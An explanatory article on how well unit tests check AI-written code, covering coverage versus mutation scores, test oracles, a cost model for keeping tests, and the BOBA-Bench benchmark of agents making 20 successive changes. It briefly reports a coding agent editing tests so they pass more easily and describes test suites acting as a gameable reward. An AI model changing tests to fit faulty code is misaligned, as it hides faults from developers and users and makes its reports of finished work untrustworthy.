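# Unit tests as a check on AI-generated code

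## What a unit test checks and how a test suite catches regressions

A unit test is a short program that runs one small part of a larger program and compares the result with an expected value. Developers write unit tests alongside their code, keep them for years, and rerun them all whenever somebody changes that code. The whole collection is called a test suite, and its main use is to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before a change but not after it. Language models now write both code and tests, often as coding agents, which are models that read and edit a codebase (a program's full set of source files), run commands and decide when the task is done. A model can produce a test file in seconds, but Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* that speed is little evidence of quality.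 A suite's value as a check depends on which faults its tests can detect.

### One change, from edit to merge

Take an online shop that ships orders of 50 dollars or more free of charge and adds 5 dollars to anything smaller. In the programming language Python the rule is a small function, a named piece of code that takes an input and gives back an answer:

```python
def shipping_cost(order_total):
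    if order_total >= 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

The sign `>=` means "greater than or equal to". A unit test for an order of exactly 50 looks like this:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free(self):
    self.assertEqual(shipping_cost(50), 0)
```

The second line is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Here, the function must return 0 when given 50. The manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing tool, defines a test case as a check for a specific response to a particular set of inputs.

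Some months later a developer, or a coding agent, gets a request: members of the shop's loyalty scheme should never pay for shipping. The new version reads:

```python
def shipping_cost(order_total, member=False):
    if member or order_total > 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

Members now ship free, as requested. But "50 or more" became "more than 50", so a non-member whose order comes to exactly 50 now pays 5 dollars for shipping. This unintended change is easy to miss when reading the code, because the missing character is in a line that had to change anyway.

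The author first puts this version on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, rather than straight into the live shop. This is the usual practice on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code. The author then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Colleagues can comment on the changes line by line, and merging makes them part of the main version.

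A pull request usually sets off the tests as well. Under continuous integration (CI), developers add their changes to the shared code often, and a server builds the program and runs its test suite each time. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the result of each test then appears in the pull request. For the loyalty change, the output would include these lines:

```
FAIL: test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free
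AssertionError: 5 != 0
```

The function returned 5 where the test expected 0. The change's author restores the missing character, the server reruns the suite, the test passes and the change can go in. The person who wrote the test had never heard of the loyalty scheme and did not need to. An old test checks that new code still meets an old expectation, which is enough to expose a fault that the change's author was not looking for.

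A failing test stops a merge only if the project is set up that way. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a project can require certain checks to succeed before collaborators can merge. By default, administrators are exempt from this rule. A skipped check satisfies it, and anyone with permission to change the code, including automated tools, can set a check's status unless the project ties that check to a particular app. Similarly, a Python test run in which every test is marked "skip" still ends with "OK". A green tick on a pull request therefore doesn't guarantee that the tests ran and passed.

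### Coverage and mutation score

Suppose the shop had instead tested an order of 20, expecting 5, and an order of 80, expecting 0. Both tests would pass on the original function and on the faulty one, because "50 or more" and "more than 50" give the same result for 20 and 80. The faulty function would then go into use without any test failing.

This weaker suite looks complete by the most common measure, code coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of the outcomes of its decisions (here, the "yes" and the "no" of the `if`) that they trigger. The order of 80 runs the line that returns 0 and the order of 20 runs the line that returns 5, so both figures are 100%. The single test at 50 covers only half of the branches, but it finds the fault that the weaker suite misses.

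Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults, which is closer to what the shop cares about. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite against every copy. Testers call each copy a mutant, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. PIT, a mutation tool for Java, changes `>=` to `>` by default, which is the same mistake as in the shipping function. Its introduction, *Basic Concepts*, uses this change as its example.

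Six mutants of the original shipping function are enough to show how the measures differ. One charges for shipping on an order of exactly $50, one reverses the rule so that small orders ship free, two move the free-shipping limit to $51 and $49, one charges $1 instead of $0, and one charges $6 instead of $5.

| Order totals tested | Lines run | Branches run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80, with no assertions | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
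| 20 and 80 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 20, 50 and 80 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| 20, 49, 50 and 80 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

Four of the five suites have full coverage, but their mutation scores range from zero to 100%. The first row is the extreme case that Al-Ahmad and colleagues warn about, in which tests run every line and check nothing. They found a milder form of this when they had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes under four prompts. Coverage was near its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, so it could not distinguish good suites from poor ones, but mutation scores did differ.

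A test suite can't always reach a full mutation score, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a program has just set a number to 2, checking for "at least 1" gives the same result as checking for "more than 1", so no test can tell the two apart. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) points out that both measures also concern only the code as written, and not whether it does everything its documentation promises. If the shop had advertised free returns and nobody had built them, there would be no code to cover or mutate.

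Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined how well these scores track the detection of real bugs. They used 11 language models to generate more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed version of the method and failed on the faulty one. When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, those with higher average branch coverage tended to find more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). Mutation scores correlated equally well with bug detection. Both results rest on only 13 data points, one per model setting. Among suites from the same model, the scores were only weakly related to bug detection, so a high score is better evidence about which model to use than about whether a particular suite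 will catch the next bug.

### Where the expected value comes from

The expected result of 0 in the shop's test came from the shop's shipping policy. Testers call the source of the correct result the test oracle. It can be a written specification, a person who knows what the program is for, or a second program that people already trust. These oracles give precise verdicts, but *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that many real projects lack them. The easiest substitute is the implicit oracle, which needs no specification because it treats any crash or endless loop as a failure. It would miss the shop's error, because a program can charge 5 dollars for a free delivery without crashing or looping forever.

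That leaves a shortcut that automatic test generators have used for decades, which is to run the program as it stands, record what it does, and treat that as correct. This is called a regression oracle, and it works well as long as the earlier behaviour was right. If the shop's programmer had typed `>` on the first day, a generator that ran the function on 50 would get 5 and write a test that expects 5. The test would pass and raise coverage, but it would fail when somebody corrected the mistake. Such a test is called a fault-enforcing test.

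Language models make this mistake too, though they can sometimes work out from names and context what the code ought to do. Zhao and colleagues describe a Java library function that should report whether two pieces of text are the same. The faulty version gave the wrong answer when the texts were stored in different formats. With the same prompt, one model wrote a test asserting that two copies of "abc" are equal when it received the fixed code, and a test asserting that they are not when it received the faulty code. Across the whole experiment, when models worked from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests found the fault, however the researchers grouped the results.

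### Hardening tests and catching tests

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) define these ideas precisely in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. R is a revision, meaning one version of the program in its history, and Parent(R) is the version just before it. For a test t, Passes_R(t) and Fails_R(t) indicate whether t passed or failed on R, and Oracle_R(t) indicates what should have happened.

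A hardening test passes on the current revision and guards against later ones. More exactly, it passes on R, and there is some possible next revision R′ on which it fails and ought to fail. A regression-catching test passes on the parent, fails on the current revision, and is right to fail. With ∧ for "and" and ∃ for "there exists":

```
Hardening test for R:
  Passes_R(t) ∧ ∃R′ [ Parent(R′) = R ∧ Fails_R′(t) ∧ Oracle_R′(t) = fail ]

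Regression-catching test for R:
  Passes_Parent(R)(t) ∧ Fails_R(t) ∧ Oracle_R(t) = fail
```

The shop's test at exactly 50 was a hardening test on the original function, because it would rightly fail on the next revision, the loyalty edit. Once that edit arrived, the unchanged test became a regression-catching test. If the loyalty edit had charged members by mistake, a new test for members would have caught a different kind of fault. That test could not have run on the original function, which did not distinguish members from other customers, and Harman and colleagues call it a functionality-catching test.

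They call their definition of hardening weak because it does not require the test to be right about the current program. A strong hardening test must also satisfy Oracle_R(t) = pass, meaning that passing on the current program is the correct result. Their example is a test that checks that a new product starts with an empty list of suppliers. If the assertion is written carelessly in Python, it also accepts a product with no list at all, so the test passes on a program that already has that fault.

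A test can reveal a fault in R only by failing on R, so a generator that keeps only the tests that pass on R discards every test that reveals an existing fault. In the shop that had `>` from the first day, the generator would discard the correct test (50 should cost 0) because it fails, and keep the incorrect one (50 should cost 5) because it passes. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap. Mutation testing does not avoid this problem, because it needs a suite that already passes on the unmutated program. Zhao and colleagues left it out of their faulty-code experiment for that reason.

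There are two ways to bring in the missing information. The easier way is to show each generated test to an engineer, who only has to judge whether the assertion is reasonable, which Harman and colleagues estimate may take seconds. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the harder way, which is to generate tests that are meant to fail on a proposed change and then work out which failures reveal real bugs.

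### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Benchmarks that grade coding agents, such as SWE-bench, use the same before-and-after comparison. Their makers take a change that developers made to a real project, along with its tests, and run the tests on the code from before and after the change. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and pass after it, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check existing behaviour that the change must preserve. An agent starts from the old code, usually without seeing these tests, and solves the task only if both groups pass on its version.

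In the loyalty example, "a member's order of 20 ships free" is a fail-to-pass test, and "an order of exactly 50 ships free" is a pass-to-pass test. An agent that submits the edit with the missing character passes the member test and fails the test at 50, so the benchmark counts the task as unsolved. But pass-to-pass tests can only catch regressions in behavior that the project's own suite checked. If that suite had tested only orders of 20 and 80, the same faulty edit would count as a success.

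### Failures without a fault

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another although the code hasn't changed. The cause is usually something outside the function, such as the clock, the network or the order in which the tests run. If the shop shipped everything free on Fridays and the function read today's date, a test expecting 5 for an order of 20 would fail every Friday. Flaky tests can make a benchmark unreliable because a test that happens to fail on the old code and pass on the new code looks like a fail-to-pass test, even though the code change didn't affect the result. Running each test several times on both versions catches many of these cases.

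A flaky failure is one kind of false alarm, meaning a test failure that does not point to a fault in the program. Google, drawing on its own engineering, describes another, the brittle test, which fails when someone reorganises the code without changing what it does. In its example, an engineer adds a feature in a couple of dozen lines and then spends the rest of the day dealing with failing tests, none of which had found a bug.

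Sometimes a test fails because the requirement has changed. If the shop raises its limit to 60 dollars, the test at 50 fails even though the program is right, and the author has to edit the test to expect 5. An author who had broken the rule by accident and just wanted the failure to go away would make the same edit, and only someone who knows the shop's policy can tell which happened. Python's manual recommends keeping tests in a separate file, partly because that reduces the temptation to change them to fit the code.

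Engineers eventually stop using a tool that wastes their time with false alarms, so Harman and colleagues propose setting a minimum precision before considering how many bugs the tests find. They suggest a minimum of 0.8, which allows at most one false alarm for every four real catches.

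## The argument that cheaper tests make test suites more valuable

Tests take time to write and run, and false alarms waste developers' time, so developers have always had to decide which tests are worth having. Now that language models can write tests quickly, many developers think projects should have far more of them. In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, a letter of September 17, 2025, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng admits he never adopted test-driven development (writing the tests before the code) because the tests were so much work. Ng's teams now ask AI to write them.

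The case for more tests rests on four claims that people often run together:

- Agents make more changes, so there are more chances to break something.
- People read less of the code, so the other checks on it are weaker.
- An agent can use a failing test to correct itself.
- Models write tests for almost nothing.

Only the last claim depends on tests being easier to write. Even if people still wrote every test by hand, tests would be more useful when code changes more, people read less of it, and models correct their own code.

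### More changes and fewer readers

AI seems to increase the number of changes. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track their software teams. On average, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests. The changes are also getting bigger, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which draws on data from over 400 companies. A bigger change touches more existing code, so it is more likely to break any particular behaviour.

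It is harder to tell how much more breaks. In January 2026, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) put the rise in incidents per pull request at about 24%. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a rise of 242.7%, from March 2026 data by Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The two figures differ tenfold, so they probably don't measure the same thing. An incident is a fault that got past every check, so a rise could come from more faults, weaker checks or both.

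The evidence on whether people read agents' code is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests by agents have no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. Among those with any recorded review, 58.77% had reviews from agents only, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. Review may be becoming more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of projects that merged all their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

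In the same study, though, projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed merged 69% of the agents' test changes without review, compared with 25% of the agents' bug fixes. So tests may be the code people read least, and it's possible that nobody has checked whether their expected values are right.

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google Cloud that requires AI-generated test coverage. The team's reviewers can approve a colleague's change on condition that the tests pass, which avoids a 12-hour wait between time zones. Boonstra also reports "approval fatigue", in which people who get a stream of small requests start to click "Approve" by reflex.

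### Tests as feedback for the agent

An agent with access to a test suite can edit the code, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The agent can tell from the shipping test's message, "5 != 0", that something is wrong and roughly where to look. A pass is useful too, because it gives the agent a reason to stop.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how much an outside check can affect a model's edits. Three models were asked to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made them in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the rest. When an automatic checker reported no problems, the models left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The checker looked for rule violations and was not a test suite, and five pull requests is a small sample.

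Tests also carry information between sessions, which is useful because an agent usually starts each one with no memory of the last. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that one developer built without writing any code by hand. The coding assistant later split a 2,434-line file into seven modules over several sessions. It reran a suite of 492 tests in each new session, so it did not have to rely on the previous session's account of what worked.

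The danger is that passing the tests becomes the goal. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when an agent's work ends once the tests pass, the test suite functions as a reward. Far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the full specification, and the agent has no incentive to distinguish programs that meet the specification from those that only pass the tests. The agent can also change the tests, and Ng reports that a coding agent did this to make them easier to pass.

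### The value of keeping one test

A short formula brings the claims together. The net value of keeping one test is

```
N·p·d·L − (W + N·r + N·f·h)
```

where

- N is the number of changes to the program while the test is in the suite
- p is the chance that a change breaks the behaviour that the test covers
- d is the chance that, when this happens, the test fails and no other check would have caught the fault
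- L is the loss if the fault escapes
- W is the cost of writing the test, and r the cost of running it once
- f is the chance of a false alarm on any one change, and h the cost of handling it

More code changes raise N. When reviewers read less of the code, d rises because they catch fewer faults before the tests do. Making tests easier to write lowers W. Self-correction by the agent has no separate term, but it can lower h if the agent handles the test failures.

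For example, suppose that one change in 2,000 breaks the shop's free-shipping rule (p = 0.0005), that in half of those cases only the test would catch the fault (d = 0.5), and that an escaped fault costs $2,000 in refunds and lost orders. The test's expected benefit is 0.0005 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $0.50 per change. Running it costs $0.05. If false alarms occur on 1% of changes (f = 0.01) and each costs $20 to sort out, they add an average of $0.20. That leaves $0.25 per change to cover the cost of writing the test.

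| Test | N | W | d | h | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 100 | $50 | 0.5 | $20 | −$25 |
| Written by a model | 100 | $1 | 0.5 | $20 | $24 |
| Written by a model, more changes | 500 | $1 | 0.5 | $20 | $124 |
| Shares the code's mistakes | 500 | $1 | 0.2 | $20 | −$26 |
| Shares the code's mistakes, cheap repair | 500 | $1 | 0.2 | $2 | $64 |

A test that costs $50 to write needs 200 changes to pay for itself, while one that costs $1 needs four. Cheaper test writing therefore makes the biggest difference for code that changes rarely or won't be around for long. It matters much less for a test that runs on thousands of changes, because the saving stays at $49 however long the project keeps the test.

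The formula gives the value of one test, and that value changes as other tests are added. If a second test fails on exactly the same faults as the first, d falls to zero for both because neither is the only check on those faults, although deleting both would lose the full $0.50 per change. Agents may well write many such tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write new suites for 240 open-source projects. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the human developers had, but each covered an average of 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. The new suites caught more mutants overall, but having seven times as many tests clearly does not make a suite worth seven times as much.

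Software economists had similar models long before language models could write code. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) weighs the costs of setting up a check, running it and repairing what it finds against the failures it prevents in use. When a team combines several checks, the model credits each one only with the faults that earlier ones missed, which is the role of d here. But the model includes no cost for false alarms and assumes that developers perfectly remove every fault they find. Both simplifications are unsafe when an agent writes the tests and repairs the failures.

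### Tests that share the code's mistakes

The cheapest way to get a test is to ask the model that has just written the code, but some of the tests it writes will be fault-enforcing. If that lowers d to 0.2, the expected benefit falls to $0.20 per change, while running the test and dealing with false alarms still cost $0.25. The test then loses five cents on every change, even if W is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, a test can be worth writing only if d is above 0.25.

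Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on short programming tasks. They kept only programs that gave wrong answers and whose faults were not easy to expose. Tests that a model generated after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests generated independently of that code detected 25%. If the same ratio held for the shop, d would drop from 0.5 to 0.28, and the test would earn three cents per change. This estimate is rough because the study covered faults in new code rather than later regressions.

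Using a different model to write the tests may not help much. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), models repaired programs after a change in software that the programs relied on. Tests from the same model let through an average of 16.1% of the wrong repairs, and tests from other models let through 18.7%. The test writer's skill seemed to matter more than its independence. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services. A verifier with a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or code, caught more of them than the builder's own tests did, while a verifier from another provider added nothing. These results suggest that what a model has just seen matters more than which model it is.

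But tests written independently of the code also produce false alarms. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and correct code by human developers passed those suites in only 30% to 56% of cases. The false-alarm rate per test must be lower, because one bad test is enough to fail a whole suite, but a project that kept these suites unchanged would have a serious problem with f.

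Old tests largely avoid this problem because, like the shop's test at exactly 50, they were written before the request that the agent may have misunderstood. The low value of d applies mostly to tests that an agent writes or edits in the same session as the change. This is a reason to value the existing suite more than new tests that arrive with the code.

### Who repairs a failing test

In the last row of the table, d stays at 0.2 but the cost of a false alarm, h, falls from $20 to $2, and the test goes from losing 5 cents per change to earning 13 cents. A lower h is plausible if an agent investigates the failure instead of an engineer. This test would cover its running costs at any h below $15.

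But this assumes that the agent can tell a false alarm from a real fault, which is difficult when false alarms are far more common. Over 500 changes, the test would raise five false alarms, while the expected number of real breaks is only 0.25. An agent that always blamed the test would be right about 95% of the time, but it would make the test useless by dismissing every real break.

An agent can respond to a failing test in two wrong ways. It can edit the test when the program is at fault, which loses the benefit of catching the fault. With d at 0.2 and h at $2, the test costs more than it saves once the agent does this for more than 65% of real faults. The agent can also edit the program when the test is out of date, for example by reversing the shop's deliberate move to a $60 limit. Fixing that mistake would cost far more than $2.

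### Where practitioners would put the tests

Ng wants agents to write tests mainly for infrastructure that other code builds on. A bug in a web page is usually easy to see, and the developer can tell the agent to fix it, so Ng rarely asks for extensive tests there. A bug in a deep component, such as one that corrupts a database record only in rare cases, may surface weeks later in another part of the program. In the formula, L and d are both high for such components and lower for the page. Ng's later letter *The AI Engineering Skills Map In Detail* describes workflows with fully automated testing, so that the agent can detect when it has finished. People review how the program behaves and only infrequently read its code, but they also have to check that the tests match what they want.

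Osmani argues that whoever submits a pull request should include new tests or a demonstration that it works. He proposes a short "PR Contract" that states the purpose of the change, the proof, the level of risk and the one or two places where a reviewer's judgement is most useful. For solo developers, who may read little of their code, tests are the main safeguard. In a team, a person still has to sign off, and code that handles payments, logins or secrets needs closer human review whatever the test results. Ng is more willing to let people stop reading the code. Both would presumably agree that a passing suite is weak evidence if nobody has looked at what it tests.

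The investor Garry Tan's simpler rule is "90% coverage, every PR, no exceptions." Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk, quotes and disagrees with this rule in the company's *Test Coverage Won't Save You*. Cooper accepts that tests are necessary, but argues that they only check that code does what it did before, not whether that was the right thing to do. Suppose that a codebase has three slightly different ways to fetch data. If an agent copies one and writes tests around it, cleaning up the duplication means changing the tests as well. High coverage can "fossilize" a bad design in this way. Summarising the argument in *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You*, Pike (2026) says that tests make it harder to improve the wider coherence of a codebase, which is what agents are worst at.

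Part of this harm appears in the formula as false alarms, because tests tied to a bad design fail when somebody improves it. The formula misses the rest, because nobody records the improvements that people never attempted. Forestwalk adds automatic checks on the program's structure, such as which parts may call each other and how large the files sent to the browser may grow. A nightly check also looks for tests that protect designs the company has since rejected. This is one company's experience, and Cooper gives no figures for how often its tests got in the way.

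Willison (2026) notes that agents copy the testing patterns they find, so new tests tend to match the quality of the existing ones. A clean suite would then be worth more than the formula suggests, because it improves later tests, and a poor one would be worth less.

### Unit tests or end-to-end tests

An end-to-end test runs the whole application as a user would. For the shop, it might open the site, fill a basket, pay and check the confirmation. These tests are slow, they fail for many unrelated reasons, and their failures are hard to diagnose. So the usual advice has been to write many unit tests and only a few end-to-end ones.

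Nikhra (2026) argues in *Why AI-Assisted Development Is Raising the Value of E2E Testing* that AI-written code often looks right in isolation but makes wrong assumptions about the rest of the system, and that unit tests from the same model can be wrong in the same way. Nikhra wants more end-to-end tests for login, checkout and other critical paths, but would still leave most of the coverage to smaller tests.

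Weber and colleagues saw something similar in the grading application, which had 804 tests for about 9,000 lines of code. Four features passed the full suite and then failed in use. The tests had replaced outside components with mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers. A document preview failed because real browsers block the method it used, and another feature produced nothing because a length limit had cut off the language model's reply. Weber and colleagues suggest that when tests take little effort to produce, coverage grows fastest where tests are easy to write and stays thin at the boundaries, where the serious faults are. The worst fault, which did not involve mocks, was that edits to one exam appeared in another. Hundreds of tests and an automated check of the interface missed it before a person noticed it on the screen, so end-to-end tests can miss serious faults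 too.

The formula supports Nikhra's selective approach. An end-to-end test of the checkout might have p = 0.002, since many kinds of change can break the checkout, and d = 0.5. If each run costs $0.50 and 3% of changes cause a false alarm at $20 each, the test costs $1.10 per change. With L at $2,000, it saves an average of $2.00 per change. For a rarely used page where a fault costs $200, a test with the same p and d would save only $0.20 at the same cost. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why requiring an end-to-end test for every page would be a mistake.

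A more radical objection is that small unit tests are the wrong thing to ask for. In *agentic testing*, Luu had agents implement Zstd, a data compression format, under 26 different instructions with 160 runs each. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as agents with no testing instructions, and did worse. Luu thinks people who are serious about correctness have moved towards randomised testing, which generates large numbers of inputs, and that agents rarely do this well without guidance. The differences between conditions were small, and Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. The agents were also writing a new program, so the result is weak evidence about whether old unit tests catch regressions.

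### Replacing the human reviewer

One response to people reading less code is to stop requiring them to read it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now do everything human code review does, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes can wait for days. Monperrus considers having agents write code and people approve it a dead end, because people cannot keep up and end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change instead, with people stepping in for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be accountable.

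Monperrus presents no new experiment. Much of the evidence that agents are capable comes from SWE-bench, where they went from solving about 2% of tasks to more than 70% in roughly two years. SWE-bench grades code by running tests, so it is odd evidence for removing a check meant partly to catch what tests miss. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) provides evidence against removing it. Of the pull requests reviewed only by agents, 45.20% were merged, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. But a merge doesn't prove quality, and maintainers may leave the contributions they care least about to the agents.

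Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may miss the same security flaws, and recommends specialised models for security and several independent reviewers elsewhere. If agent reviewers catch what human reviewers used to catch, d doesn't rise when people stop reading the code, and the claim about weaker checks loses its force. If they miss what the writing agent missed, a test whose expected value came from a person or a specification becomes more valuable.

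### What the evidence would have to show

Counting pull requests is not enough to test the claim about more changes, because the count measures the number of changes (N) but not the chance that each one breaks something (p). Researchers would have to run a project's older tests after each change and compare how often agents and people break something in changes of similar size. Benchmarks that track agents through many changes come closest to this.

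Testing the claim about reading requires comparing the faults that reach users in projects where people stopped reading the code with those in similar projects where people kept reading it, using the same agents in both. Review comments are a poor substitute for this comparison, because some people read code without leaving comments and others comment after only skimming it.

To test self-correction, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without an existing test suite and grade the results with hidden tests. They would also need to record how often the agent changed a test when it should have changed the code.

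Few people dispute that models write tests cheaply, but *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how much maintenance agent-written suites will need in the long run. It proposes tracking how often developers remove, rewrite or disable such tests. Those figures would give a better idea of f and h, but researchers would also need to know the reason for each edit. If agents rewrote a suite to match every code change, it would always pass, and its d would be close to zero.

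## Benchmarks that follow agents through many changes

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote, grade the result and throw it away. In a real project the result stays, and the next change has to build on it. BOBA-Bench, which two Amazon researchers published in November 2026 with *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, keeps the agent's code through 20 changes in a row. It measures how often agents break things that worked and how much it helps to have something other than the agent check the code.

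### How BOBA-Bench works

The researchers searched the histories of open-source Python projects for stretches where developers changed both the program and its tests. A stretch became a "request" if the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. Language models then described the behaviour that the tests check, without seeing the developers' code. Twenty consecutive requests from one project make a chain, and the benchmark has 280 chains from 140 projects. For a typical request, the developers had changed 73 lines in three files.

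An agent receives the change requests one at a time. For each request, it starts a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones, edits the code, runs any commands it chooses, and submits its work when it decides it is done. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result. It receives the next request whether or not the tests passed, and builds on the code as it stands.

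The researchers call it a silent miss when a request's own tests fail, and a regression when a test that passed before the request fails after it. One request can cause both.

The researchers told the agents not to modify tests, and they never added the developers' tests for each request to the project. The suite that an agent could run therefore stayed close to the one at the start of the chain, whereas the real developers added tests as they went. So the main results come from agents working without the growing test suite that a well-run project has.

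### How many chains survive

Ten models attempted every chain eight times: four Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, two GLM models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test, even if the agent broke something and repaired it later. On average the agents completed 51% of chains, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7%. Just over 39% of attempts met a stricter measure, which requires every request to pass on the first try and nothing to break at any point.

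| Model | Chains completed | Completed with nothing missed or broken | Attempts with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
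| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The individual requests are not especially hard for these models. Taken one at a time, the agents completed about 95% of them. The trouble is that small failure rates compound. Depending on the model, a chain with no failures so far picked up its first one at about 3% to 6% of requests, and this rate did not fall as the chain went on. At 4.6%, which is close to the average, the chance of getting through all 20 requests without a failure is

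```
(1 − 0.046)^20 = 0.954^20 ≈ 0.39
```

The researchers did this calculation with each model's own rate, and the result was within three points of the strict result for all ten models. To complete four in five chains without a failure, an agent could fail only about 1% of the time.

Models tend to fail in the same places, so trying again with a different model helps less than one might hope. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain of either kind would be expected. When two models failed in the same chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

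### What the agents broke

One of the chains comes from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers a programmer places above a function to turn it into a command or to give it arguments and options. Each decorator had to work alone, so putting just the "argument" decorator above a function would register a command under that function's name. GPT-5.6 Sol built this, and its code passed.

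Request 9 asked for the three markers to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It concluded that there was nothing to protect because the markers were "only just added in the latest commit". It then redesigned them, and an "argument" marker on its own no longer registered anything. All 41 application tests in the project passed, the agent submitted, and the hidden test for request 9 passed too. But two hidden tests from request 8 failed because the agent had broken its own work from that request. If those two tests had been in the project, the agent could have seen them fail before it submitted.

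Regressions made up 29% of the 4,787 failed requests and 44% of the first failures in a chain. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so a reviewer who ran only the new tests would have approved the change. Of the first failures that were regressions, 85% broke at least one test from an earlier request in the same chain. The most recent request whose test broke was typically three back, and in over a third of cases it was five or more back.

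These counts also give a rough value for p × d in the formula for what a test is worth. Across the ten models, 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or about one in 40, broke at least one older test. They broke 5,639 tests in total, and each request ran against roughly 100 hidden tests on average, so the chance that one request breaks one particular test is about one in 1,000. This figure corresponds to p × d because all these breaks had got past the agent's own testing and nobody reviewed the code. The shop example assumed 0.0005 × 0.5, or one in 4,000. A project with a fuller suite would presumably see fewer breaks per test, since some of its tests would overlap.

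Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within a request or two. Mistakes left in the code also made the next request harder. In an experiment with Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, agents that continued from code with an unnoticed mistake failed 22% to 29% of the next requests. The same models failed 6% to 14% of those requests when they started from the developers' code. The gap was smallest for Fable 5, where it could be due to chance.

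### How far to trust the failure counts

Some of these failures are probably the benchmark's fault. A model that labelled the failures flagged the tests or the description as a possible cause in a third of cases. A second model reran the suspicious and unlabelled cases and concluded that in 795 of them (17% of all failures), a hidden test was stricter than the description or conflicted with it. These labels are uncertain, because two models labelling an earlier set of failures chose the same cause only 55% of the time. Still, very few of the failed requests were impossible, since another model or another attempt passed 96% of them when starting from correct code.

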